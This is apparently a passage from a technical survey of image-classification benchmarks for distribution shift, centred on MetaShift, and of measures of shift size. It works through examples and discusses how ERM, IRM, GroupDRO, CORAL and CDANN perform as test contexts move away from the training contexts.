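Before MetaShift, He, Shen and Cui (2019), in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, built a smaller collection called NICO. They chose ten animals and nine vehicles, then looked for tags that often accompanied each one in a large dataset of shared photos. They removed unsuitable tags by hand, used the rest as contexts, and searched Google and Bing for phrases that combined each class with its contexts. They then checked that the images matched the phrases and tried to balance the number of images per context. NICO contains about 25,000 images in 188 contexts.

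This design lets researchers vary the proportions of the contexts in the training data or leave some contexts out. He et al. also describe an adversarial version, in which a context is missing from the training images of one class but present in those of others. For instance, the training images might show many other animals on snow but no dogs on snow. A model could then learn that snow is evidence against "dog", and the test would include dogs on snow.

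Some of NICO's contexts describe what an animal is doing or what colour it is, rather than where it is. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) lists ten contexts for each of six animals, including "on grass", "on beach", "eating" and "lying" for dogs, and "black", "brown" and "white" for bears. A dog can eat while standing on grass, so two contexts may describe the same scene. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) set out to use different backgrounds for training and testing, but found that few of the contexts were distinct environments, so it ignored them and split the images by colour.

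NICO's classes also had different sets of contexts. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in NICO++, whose 80 classes share ten contexts. Each class also has ten contexts of its own. Each shared context covers several situations. "Water", for example, includes swimming, being in a pool and being in a river. Zhang and colleagues used over 32,000 search phrases to download more than a million images. Two annotators checked each image, and the dataset includes only the roughly 232,400 that both accepted.

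A search phrase specifies the class and one context, but the photographs still differ in other ways. A search for dogs on snow may return more huskies than a search for dogs on a beach. If a model's accuracy differs between the two sets, the breed may be part of the reason. MetaShift's longer lists of tags can reveal some of these differences if annotators recorded them.

In BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues used a hierarchy of classes instead of contexts. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "bear" or "fruit", and randomly assigned the original classes within each group to training or testing. The hierarchy came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, which groups some things that look nothing alike, such as umbrellas and roofs (both are "coverings"). Santurkar and colleagues removed such groups, put classes of similar breadth on the same level, and built four tasks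 with 13 to 30 broad classes each.

BREEDS checked that its tasks were reasonable by showing people training images from two unnamed broad classes and asking them to sort new images into the two groups. People did only slightly worse on the unseen subclasses than on familiar ones, and in two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. The MetaShift paper reports no similar check with people. The training and test images in a BREEDS task come from the same dataset, which rules out differences in how the images were collected. But a new subclass may also come with a new background, such as snow behind polar bears, and the class labels don't separate the two effects.

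WILDS, a collection of ten datasets assembled by Koh and colleagues, divides data by where it came from. One dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, and another has 455,954 pieces of tissue slides from five hospitals. Others contain product reviews by different users and computer code from different projects. These divisions match real decisions, such as whether to use a model in a new hospital. But two camera traps differ in much more than their backgrounds, so dividing the data this way doesn't show which difference matters.

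Koh and colleagues examined more datasets than they included in WILDS, keeping only those in which the shift substantially lowered performance. WILDS is therefore suited to testing remedies for harmful shifts, but not to measuring how often shifts do harm.

| Method | What the builders control | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tags (MetaShift) | Which tagged objects or settings appear | The effect of anything without a tag |
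| Search phrases (NICO, NICO++) | The class, one context per image and the number of images | Other differences between images from different searches |
| Class hierarchy (BREEDS) | Which subclasses appear in training and testing | Whether the object or its usual background causes an error |
| Data sources (WILDS) | Which hospital, camera, country or user supplies the data | Which of many simultaneous changes causes an error |

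MetaShift's main advantages are that it has many contexts and that more are easy to add. NICO++ has fewer contexts, but its images were checked for this purpose, while MetaShift relies on tags that people wrote for other reasons.

### Missing and wrong tags

Visual Genome's annotators left out many objects. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) attributes this partly to the huge number of possible labels, which it puts at 33,877 before cleaning. The paper compares an object detector trained to treat every unlabelled region as background with one trained to allow that such a region may contain an object. The second did clearly better on Visual Genome in every setting tested, as one would expect if many labels are missing.

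Visual Genome's tags are particularly weak on places. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, found that only 40% of the answers to Visual Genome's own questions appeared in the structured record of the image. Some of the other answers don't name anything visible, so not all of them point to missing tags. But for questions that began with "where", most of the missing answers were places such as "bedroom", "street" or "zoo", which are the contexts that a test of context needs. The cleaned version that Liang and Zou used has fields for location and weather, but both were empty for the cat on the dock.

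A missing tag leaves an image out of a subset but does not add any wrong images to it. Missing tags cause problems when a test depends on a context being absent from the training set. Suppose the training set is meant to contain no shelves. Removing every image in dog(shelf) still leaves any images of dogs in front of untagged shelves, so the model trains on a context that is supposed to be new to it.

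Missing tags also change the meta-graph. In the invented example, suppose the annotators had overlooked the sink in 12 of the 24 images that show both a sink and a faucet. The sink subset would shrink from 40 images to 28, and its overlap with the faucet subset would fall from 0.8 to 12 / 28 = 0.43. The two contexts would seem less similar, even though the photographs had not changed.

Wrong tags put images in subsets where they don't belong. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a vision model's internal representations, excluded MetaShift for this reason. A manual check of the cat and dog images found several with the wrong animal or context, and some that showed neither the animal nor the object in their tags. *SwordBench* gives examples but no error rate, and it did not examine the other classes. The problem still matters because researchers use the cat and dog classes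 most often, as in *HSFM*.

Cleaning the tags automatically is difficult. *DeiSAM* (2024), which finds objects from indirect descriptions, reports that some errors in Visual Genome can't be corrected without another way of identifying the objects. It also found large differences between versions of the annotations, and some kinds of object were missing from an older version. *Haystack* (2023) calls a complete record of the objects and relations in each image nearly impossible, so its dataset also records relations that annotators checked and found to be absent. A similar tag for "no shelf" would let MetaShift's users distinguish images that have no shelf from images where annotators overlooked one.

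The collection can also inherit social biases. Liang and Zou warn that women with snowboards, for example, may be rare in the data, and that annotators may have labelled people as male by default when their gender was unclear. Because "male" and "female" are among MetaShift's attributes, this default would put people of unclear gender in the "male" subsets, and a model's accuracy on those subsets would partly depend on how it handles these people.

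### Are impure subsets more realistic?

Liang and Zou reply that noise in the tags can make the tasks "more challenging and more realistic". They argue that few people would collect a set of dog photographs taken only indoors, but a set that is 80% indoor and 20% outdoor is quite plausible.

This is a good argument about training data. Real training sets are mixtures, and a method that works only with perfectly sorted images would be of little use. But tag errors make the proportions of the mixture uncertain, which matters most when one group is very small. In Liang and Zou's hardest subpopulation test, cats outdoors and dogs indoors are supposed to make up 1% of the training images. If 2% of all the indoor and outdoor tags were wrong, the true share would be

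0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.96%

The model would see about three times as many exceptions as intended, and the test would be easier than its label suggests.

The argument is much weaker for test data. Take a classifier that gets 98% of outdoor dogs right but only 50% of indoor dogs. If a fifth of the images in the indoor test group were really taken outdoors, its measured accuracy on that group would be

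0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 98% = 59.6%

The classifier would seem almost ten points better at recognising indoor dogs than it is. If a fifth of the outdoor group were also misplaced, the measured gap between the groups would shrink from 48 points to 28.8.

Sorting errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second classifier relies more on shape and gets 80% of indoor dogs and 85% of outdoor dogs right. It beats the first classifier by 30 points on correctly sorted indoor dogs. On the impure group, it scores 81%, and its lead falls to 21.4 points. It still scores higher, but a smaller real advantage could become indistinguishable from chance.

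Wrong class labels lower the score a perfect classifier can get. If 6 of the 129 test images labeled as dogs with shelves showed cats, a perfect classifier would score 95.3% (123 of 129). A classifier that made the same mistakes as the annotators could score higher.

Test sets this small can be checked by hand. Researchers could correct the errors in them and leave the noise in the training data, which would keep the realism that Liang and Zou want without making the score less accurate.

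## How is the size of a shift measured?

MetaShift includes a distance between any two subsets of the same class, so users can choose how large a shift to set up. Liang and Zou compute this distance from the meta-graph alone. They give each subset a position in space, placing subsets joined by a heavy edge close together. The shift distance d is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two subsets' positions.

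### Positions from the meta-graph

Consider again the four invented cat subsets, which form a chain from faucet to sink to window to fence with edge weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. If each subset i gets a single number xᵢ as its position, the goal is to make this sum small:

Σ Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between subsets i and j, and the sum counts each pair once. Minimizing the sum tends to place subsets joined by a heavy edge close together. Without further conditions, the sum would be smallest with all four subsets at the same point. Liang and Zou therefore require the positions to add up to zero and their squares to add up to one.

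The solution comes from the graph Laplacian L, a matrix with one row and one column per subset. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of a subset's edges, and every other entry is minus the weight of the edge between two subsets:

| | Faucet | Sink | Window | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faucet | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Window | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Fence | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

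An eigenvector of L is a list of positions x that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix, so that Lx = λx for some number λ, its eigenvalue. If the squares of the positions add up to one, λ equals the sum that we want to make small. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, but its eigenvector gives all four subsets the same position, which the conditions rule out. The next eigenvalue is about 0.14, and its eigenvector is

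(0.51, 0.42, −0.22, −0.71)

Faucet is therefore 0.09 from sink, 0.73 from window and 1.23 from fence. It shares no image with window or fence, so overlap alone could not show which of the two is closer.

Liang and Zou place a merged subset at the average of its original subsets' positions, weighted by the number of images in each. This puts the merged faucet and sink subsets at 0.46 and the merged window and fence subsets at −0.49, so the distance between them is 0.95.

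Positions can also have more than one dimension. With K dimensions, the method uses the K eigenvectors that follow the trivial one. The choice of K can change the result, but Liang and Zou do not give their value. In the example, faucet is closer to window than to fence in one dimension, but adding a second dimension puts it 1.31 from window and 1.25 from fence. With all three possible dimensions, every pair of subsets is exactly √2 (about 1.41) apart, so the distances no longer distinguish one pair from another.

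Under the stated conditions, no two subsets of any graph, merged or not, can be more than √2 apart. But Liang and Zou report distances of up to 1.52, so their program must have scaled the positions in a way the formula omits. The values of d are therefore safer for ranking the contexts of one class than for comparing classes.

The distance depends only on how often tags share images, not on the pixels, so contexts that look alike can still be far apart. Liang and Zou plotted the cat subsets and found that members of the same community lay close together. This is weak support for the distance measure, because the communities and the positions come from the same overlaps.

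The labels and the other classes do not affect d either. In Liang and Zou's test with dogs and shelves, all the training images of cats show sofas or beds. Because d is computed from the dog graph, it would be the same if the cat images showed boats instead, even though the classification task would be very different.

### Telling training data from test data

Another approach compares the inputs themselves. One mixes equal numbers of training and test images and trains a second model, a domain classifier, to tell which set each image came from. If the sets are alike, it can only guess. The proxy A-distance turns its error rate e on new images into a distance:

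proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

The distance is 0 when the domain classifier is wrong half the time and 2 when it is always right. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, prove that even with unlimited data, its accuracy cannot exceed

½ Σ max(p(x), q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the training and test data. In the running example of cats and dogs, the four groups make up 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% of the training data and 25% each of the test data. If the groups themselves stay the same, the highest possible accuracy is ½ (0.45 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 70%. The error is then 30% and the distance is 0.8.

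The domain classifier has to combine the animal with the background to reach this accuracy. In both sets, half of the photographs are indoors and half show cats, so a domain classifier that used only the background or only the animal would be wrong half the time and give a distance of zero for the same shift. A small proxy A-distance can therefore mean either that the datasets are similar or that the domain classifier is weak.

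### A bound on the test error

The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that connects this kind of distance to the test error. For any classifier h from a set H,

test error of h ≤ training error of h + ½ d_HΔH + λ

The errors here are expected errors over a whole distribution, and estimating them from samples adds further terms. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on training data and at some rate on test data. The distance d_HΔH is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. The proxy A-distance is a practical substitute for it. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

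Suppose H contains only two classifiers. One uses the animal's shape and is always right, while the other uses the place and labels every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog. Their labels differ for cats outdoors and dogs indoors, which make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the test data, so ½ d_HΔH is 0.4. Since the shape classifier makes no errors on either set, λ is zero.

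| Classifier | Training error | Bound on test error | Actual test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by place | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Goes by shape | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The bound is exact for the classifier that relies on the context and far too pessimistic for the one that ignores it. The distance is the same in both rows because it depends on the data and the set H, not on the choice of classifier.

The term λ accounts for changes in the correct label. Suppose every picture shows a circle and the correct class for circles changes between training and testing, as in the earlier example of concept shift. Any classifier is then wrong on either the training data or the test data, so λ is 1 and the bound allows any test error, even though the inputs are identical and their distance is zero. Since λ can't be calculated without test labels, a small distance between inputs does not guarantee a low test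 error.

The bound is also of little use if the datasets are very easy to tell apart, because ½ d_HΔH can then be close to 1. Images from different camera traps are easy to tell apart by their fixed backgrounds, yet the classifier in Beery and colleagues' study still recognised most of the cropped animals at new locations.

### Distances between image embeddings

Comparing embeddings is simpler than training a domain classifier for every pair of datasets. An embedding is the list of numbers that a pretrained network computes for an image. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Watch and Learn* to check whether their test images were too similar to their training images. They were training vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, to work out a rule from a few example images. The training images were synthetic and included polygons, grids and computer-generated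 scenes of simple objects.

Shabtay and colleagues computed the embeddings with the SigLIP network, which they did not train further, and measured the distance between the average embeddings of two sets. This distance has no natural unit, so they set a scale for each source of training images. On this scale, 0% is the distance to unused images from the same source, and 100% is the distance to ordinary photographs from COCO.

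Shabtay and colleagues excluded benchmarks built from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes that was also a training source, because they were too close to the training data. These benchmarks were only 8% away from the nearest training source, while all the benchmarks the researchers kept were 70–170% away. Also, 93% of the images in the CLEVR benchmarks had a near match among the training images, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (a value of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction).

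Unlike MetaShift's d, this distance accounts for the content of the images. But comparing averages can miss a shift. In the running example, the training and test sets differ only in how often each animal appears in each place. If an embedding were the sum of one vector for the animal and one for the place, the two sets would have identical average embeddings, because they have the same share of cats and the same share of indoor scenes.

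### How strongly the context predicts the label

To measure the link between the context and the label directly, Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information. For a context A and a label Y it is

2 I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(A; Y) is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the label. The result is 0 if the context gives no information about the label, and 1 if each determines the other.

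When the two animals are equally common and so are the two places, both entropies are 1 bit. If a share p of the images belongs to the minority groups, cats outdoors and dogs indoors, the formula simplifies to

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Liang and Zou used the 12%, 6% and 1% shares in the table below in their tests of subpopulation shift.

| Share of minority groups | Normalised mutual information |
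|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 12% | 0.47 |
| 6% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.92 |

Yang and colleagues use separate measures for the other types of subpopulation shift. For imbalance between classes or contexts, they divide the entropy by its highest possible value, so equal shares score 1 and a dataset with 90% dogs scores 0.47. For contexts that are missing from the training data, they record whether there are any.

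Mutual information describes a single dataset, so measuring a shift requires comparing the training and test values. Even then, a shift can go unnoticed. If the minority groups made up 10% of the training data and 90% of the test data, both sets would have a mutual information of 0.53. The context would predict the label equally well in both, but indoor scenes would mostly show cats in the training data and dogs in the test data.

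### New contexts and changed links

Ye and colleagues compare the two datasets directly and separate contexts that are new from contexts that now go with different labels. They assume that the labels are equally frequent in both sets, or that reweighting has made them so. Let z be a feature that does not define the label, such as the place. For a finite list of contexts, their two measures are

diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

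correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

The sum for diversity shift runs over contexts that occur in only one of the datasets, and the outer sum for correlation shift runs over those that occur in both. With continuous features, the sums over z become integrals. The square root gives little weight to contexts rare in either dataset. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

In the running example, both places occur in both sets, so the diversity shift is zero. The chance that an indoor animal is a cat falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance that it is a dog rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which adds up to a change of 0.8. The change outdoors is equally large. The correlation shift is therefore

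½ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.4

If the link were reversed in the test data, so that only 10% of the indoor animals were cats, the correlation shift would be 0.8. Normalised mutual information does not detect this reversal.

Now suppose that 20% of the test images, half of them cats and half dogs, show animals on boats, and the rest are as before. Boats do not occur in training, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. The correlation shift falls from 0.4 to 0.36 because the two shared places are now less common in the test data.

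Real datasets rarely have a complete list of contexts, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two shifts from images and labels. They train a network to tell the training data from the test data, so it learns features that differ between them. The network also receives the label, so it can detect that indoor cats have become rarer even if indoor scenes have not. Ye and colleagues then estimate how common each combination of features is in each dataset, and treat combinations that are almost absent from either as new.

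| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Style, such as photographs or sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| NICO | Which contexts go with animals or vehicles | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new collection of ImageNet test images | 0.01 | 0.49 |

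Most of the datasets have almost entirely one kind of shift. Terra Incognita, which comes from Beery and colleagues' camera traps, has no measured correlation shift even though each location has its own mix of species. By definition, a background that appears at only one location can contribute only to the diversity shift. The model could still have learned the link between background and species in training.

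People can hardly see a difference between the ImageNet-V2 images and the original test images, but the estimated correlation shift between the two sets is large. The estimate can't show which features are responsible.

The estimates are also rough. For a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, the diversity shift was estimated at 1.07 ± 0.80, although the maximum is 1. The NICO estimate can be checked against the number of images per context. About 96% of the training images on grass or in forests show animals, compared with 10% of the test images, and there is a similar reversal for images on snow and beaches. Applying the definition to these counts gives a correlation shift of about 0.86, much higher than the estimated 0.24, probably because the network did not recognise the contexts reliably.

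Even so, the two measures can detect changes that general distances miss. Ye and colleagues varied the link between digits and colours in a set of handwritten digits. As the test data became more like the training data, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, fell only from 0.08 to 0.06.

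### Starting from the loss of accuracy

After a model has failed, its user may care more about which change caused the failure than about the distance between the datasets. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method called DISDE, which divides the increase in a model's loss into three parts.

Let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss on input x if the label follows the training data, and R_Q(x) its expected loss if the label follows the test data. The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

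s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The increase in loss is then the sum of three differences, where E means the average over a distribution:

| Part | Formula | Possible remedy if it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Hard but familiar inputs are more common | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | Give such training examples more weight |
| The relation of label to input has changed | E_S[R_Q − R_P] | Add missing information or collect new labels |
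| Inputs are new or were rare in training | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | Collect examples of these inputs |

In practice, the weights for S come from a domain classifier. An example from the training or test data gets more weight if the classifier assigns it a higher probability of coming from the other dataset. The method needs labels for some test examples, but fewer than it would take to train a new model.

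For example, the average error of the earlier cat-and-dog classifier rose from 6.3% on the training mixture to 23.5% on equal groups. If x records both the animal and the place, the error on the shared distribution is 10.9%. The three parts of the increase are 4.6, 0 and 12.6 percentage points, so the whole increase comes from changed inputs.

If x records only the place, the first and third parts are zero, because indoor and outdoor scenes are equally common in both datasets. All 17.2 points are instead attributed to the change in how the label relates to the input. The attribution therefore depends on how we describe the input, as does the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift.

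Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on US census data by predicting whether people had a job. A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. DISDE attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. When they added education and trained again on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

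In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. DISDE attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to inputs that were new or rare in the training data, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, more of the drop came from familiar inputs. Reweighting the existing training examples then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

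DISDE can also show why reducing the distance between datasets may not help. Cai and colleagues examined a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns features that make training and test images hard to tell apart, on satellite images from before 2013 and from 2016 onwards. Compared with ordinary training, DANN lost less accuracy from changes in the features but more from changes in how the label relates to them, and overall it did no better. Reducing the distance does not lower Ben-David's bound if λ grows by as much.

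Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied which shifts matter most in tabular data. They tested 86,000 model configurations on WhyShift, their benchmark of five datasets, and found that the most common shift was a change in how labels depend on inputs. They point out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on changes in the inputs themselves, so conclusions about training methods may not hold when the relation between inputs and labels changes.

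This finding may not apply to photographs. A table often leaves out something that affects the outcome, as the census data did when it left out education, while a clear photograph usually shows everything needed to label it. But the features a network extracts from the photograph can leave out part of the animal and keep the background, and the relationship between the label and those features can then change.

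### Why a large distance need not mean a large failure

The measures use different data, which limits the questions they can answer.

| Measure | What it requires | Question |
|---|---|---|
| MetaShift's d | Tags for the images of one class | How closely do shared images link two contexts? |
| Proxy A-distance | Training and test inputs, without labels | How easily can a model tell the datasets apart? |
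| Embedding distance | Images and a pretrained network | How similar are the images on average? |
| Normalised mutual information | Labels and contexts in one dataset | How well does the context predict the label? |
| Diversity and correlation shift | Labelled data from both sets | Are the contexts new, or do they go with other labels? |
| DISDE | A trained model and labelled data from both sets | Which kind of change explains the model's loss? |

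Only DISDE uses the model's errors. The other measures describe the data, and the same change in the data can severely reduce one model's performance and leave another's unchanged. For example, in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed a connected region from the middle of each of 40 data tables and used it as the test set, which creates a diversity shift. Their model, which adds up smooth functions of single columns and pairs of columns, lost less performance on these regions than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees.

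The effect of a new context also depends on which label, if any, the model associates with it. At a distance of about 1.4 in MetaShift, a classifier trained in the ordinary way got 24% of the dogs right but 73% of the horses. This is probably because the dogs were next to shelves, and most of the indoor scenes in the training images contained cats. The horses were in barns, and the training images of elephants, which showed fences and rocks, were less likely to lead the classifier to associate barns with elephants. Since d is computed from the graph of a single class, it cannot reflect this difference.

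A distance may also measure something irrelevant to the task. Many of Shabtay and colleagues' benchmarks were about as far from the synthetic training images as unrelated photographs. Training on the synthetic images still raised the average accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 11 tasks from 62.3% to 77.4%. The model had to learn to infer a rule from examples, and that did not depend on what the images looked like.

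Models can also fail badly when the measured distance between datasets is small. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that its creators selected because a standard network misclassified them. Ye and colleagues estimate its diversity shift from ImageNet at only 0.02 and its correlation shift at 0.06, and they warn that the size of the two shifts does not indicate how difficult a dataset is.

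## How far does accuracy fall as the test context moves away?

To measure how accuracy changes with the shift distance d, Liang and Zou kept the test images fixed and changed only the context of some training images. They also compared ERM with four training methods designed for distribution shift. Every model was a small image network, ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. The results are from 2022, and larger or newer models may lose less accuracy.

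Liang and Zou took the code for all five methods from DomainBed, software built to compare such methods on equal terms (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). They used its default settings instead of tuning each method.

### What the four methods add to ordinary training

All four methods need training images from several domains, such as houses and gardens. They use the differences between these domains to look for features that might also work in a new one.

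Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives its loss as a sum over the domains e:

Σₑ [Rₑ(h) + α (dRₑ(t·h)/dt at t = 1)²]

Rₑ(h) is the average loss of model h in domain e, α is the weight of the penalty, and t multiplies all the model's scores. If the derivative is not zero, larger or smaller scores would reduce the loss in that domain.

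Suppose a model uses only the place, and 90% of the animals are in their usual place in domain A but 70% in domain B. ERM would train the model to give an indoor animal an 80% chance of being a cat. With the usual logarithmic loss, the derivative is −0.14 in A, where 80% is too low, and +0.14 in B, where it is too high. DomainBed's default for α is 100, so the penalty is about 3.8, added to a loss of 1.0. A model that always gave both animals a 50% chance would have a loss of 1.4 and no penalty, so it does better under IRM than the model that relies on the place.

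If the share were 80% in both domains, both derivatives would be zero and IRM would not discourage the shortcut. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a guarantee that IRM finds the right solution in a simple linear setting, but the guarantee requires more training domains than spurious correlations. A derivative computed from a small batch is noisy, and squaring it would add the noise to the penalty. The code in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) therefore computes the derivative separately on two halves of the batch and multiplies the results.

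Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) gives more weight to the domains with the highest loss. At each step, DomainBed multiplies a domain's weight by exp(0.01 × its loss), then rescales all the weights to sum to one. If two domains start with equal weights and one's loss stays 1 higher than the other's, its weight is about 2.7 times the other's after 100 steps.

GroupDRO fails if a large network fits every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups. Sagawa and colleagues solved the problem by stopping training early or adding a strong penalty on large network weights, which raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. DomainBed sets that penalty to zero by default, so Liang and Zou's results may understate how well GroupDRO can perform.

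Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features. For two domains with k features and covariance matrices A and B, *Deep CORAL* (2016) defines the covariance part as

(1 / 4k²) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²

For example, suppose one feature responds to fur and another to grass, and their covariance is 0.5 in one domain and 0.1 in the other. This difference adds 2 × 0.4² / 16 = 0.02 to the loss. *Deep CORAL* compared training images with unlabelled test images, while DomainBed compares the training domains with each other.

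The conditional domain-adversarial neural network (CDANN) is a variant of DANN, which learns features that make domains hard to tell apart. Liang and Zou cite *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) for it, but DomainBed's version follows a different paper. Its authors, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, add one small network per class that tries to identify an image's domain from its features, and another that does so for all classes together. The loss is

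L_class + λ (L₁ + … + L_K + L_all)

L_class is the ordinary loss, and K is the number of classes. Each of the other terms is higher when the corresponding domain network does better. The domain networks learn to raise these terms, and the main network learns to lower them.

The separate networks matter when the domains contain different mixes of classes. If most cats are in one domain and most dogs in the other, any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs also helps identify the domain, so DANN would tend to remove it. Li and colleagues weight the images for the network that handles all classes together, so that each class counts equally within a domain. In a domain with 90 cats and 10 dogs, each cat has a weight of 0.56 and each dog a weight of 5.

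None of the four methods can detect a shortcut that works equally well in all training domains. If every cat is indoors and every dog is outdoors in each domain, the penalties do not push a model to ignore the setting.

### Dogs in front of shelves

The main test uses the 129 images of dogs with shelves. The 400 training images always include the cats on sofas or beds, and only the dogs' contexts change. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

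| Training contexts of the dogs | d | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet and bed | 0.44 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 79.8 | 72.9 |
| Bag and box | 0.71 | 60.5 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Bench and bike | 1.12 | 35.7 | 38.0 | 43.4 | 48.1 | 38.0 |
| Boat and surfboard | 1.43 | 24.0 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |

With the most distant contexts, ERM labels 98 of the 129 dogs as cats, whereas guessing would mislabel only about half. It probably treats a room with a shelf as a sign of a cat, because the training dogs are on boats and surfboards. When the training dogs are pictured with cabinets and beds instead, they are mostly indoors too, and both animals appear on beds. The room is then little help in predicting the label, so the network has to use the animal.

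Each increase in d therefore seems to put the training dogs in places less like those in the test images and also make being indoors a stronger sign of a cat. Ye and colleagues measure these two changes separately, as diversity shift and correlation shift, but d doesn't distinguish them. Adding cats with boats and surfboards to the training images could separate them, because d would stay the same but the place would no longer suggest the wrong animal.

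The accuracies are also given to three digits, which is more precision than 129 test images can support. Each has a standard error of about four percentage points. ERM's fall of 60 points is far too large to be due to chance, but at the smallest distance ERM has a lead of only one image over GroupDRO. Liang and Zou give no error bars, and the four-point standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

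Another drawback of testing only on dogs is that a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 100%. A method can therefore gain accuracy by answering "dog" more often, without recognising dogs any better. Where ERM scores below 50%, a method can even beat it by guessing at random. Replacing a third of ERM's answers with coin tosses would change its accuracy from 84.4% to 72.9% at the smallest distance and from 24.0% to 32.7% at the largest. CDANN scored 72.9% and 32.6%. The match is looser at the two middle distances and does not show that CDANN guesses, but accuracy on dogs alone can't rule it out.

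### The other tasks

Liang and Zou repeated the test with three other pairs of classes. Again, the test images all belonged to one class, and only that class's training contexts changed.

| Test images | Other class in training | d | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 trucks with airplanes | Buses with clocks or traffic lights | 0.81, 1.20, 1.42, 1.52 | 95.0%, 86.3%, 70.2%, 60.9% |
| 140 horses with barns | Elephants with fences or rocks | 0.44, 0.63, 0.89, 1.44 | 96.4%, 82.1%, 79.3%, 72.9% |
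| 375 cups with coffee | Bowls with fruit or trays | 0.16, 0.47, 1.03, 1.31 | 88.8%, 76.8%, 40.1%, 27.6% |

In all four tasks, ERM's accuracy falls at every step, so d ranks the training contexts of a class correctly here. But similar distances can come with very different drops in accuracy. At a distance of 0.81, the model got 95% of the trucks right, while at 0.71 it got only 60.5% of the dogs right.

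The training contexts may explain why the losses differ. Accuracy fell most steeply for dogs and cups. In both tasks, the two classes share a training context only at the smallest distance (beds for cats and dogs, trays for bowls and cups), so context becomes a better clue to the label as d grows. Buses and trucks share a context, traffic lights, at the largest distance, and accuracy for trucks there is still 60.9%. Four tasks are too few to prove that much of the loss comes from the link between context and label, but the pattern fits that explanation.

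In a ten-class version, Liang and Zou added eight animals, including bears, cows and zebras, to the cats and dogs, and again tested on dogs with shelves. ERM's accuracy was 76.2%, 63.7%, 44.8% and 26.5% at the same four distances. Although guessing would now give only 10%, accuracy was about the same as with two classes at the largest distance and nine points higher at a distance of 1.12. A possible reason is that many of the added animals live outdoors, so an outdoor scene no longer identifies a dog and the network has to learn more about the animals themselves.

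### ERM compared with the other methods

Liang and Zou conclude that ERM is best for moderate shifts, and that the other methods usually beat it for larger ones but none does so consistently. Averaging their results over the four two-class tasks gives the following accuracies:

| Method | Smallest distance in each task | The other three distances |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| IRM | 87.6% | 63.8% |
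| GroupDRO | 87.6% | 62.8% |
| CORAL | 87.6% | 63.1% |
| CDANN | 86.8% | 62.7% |

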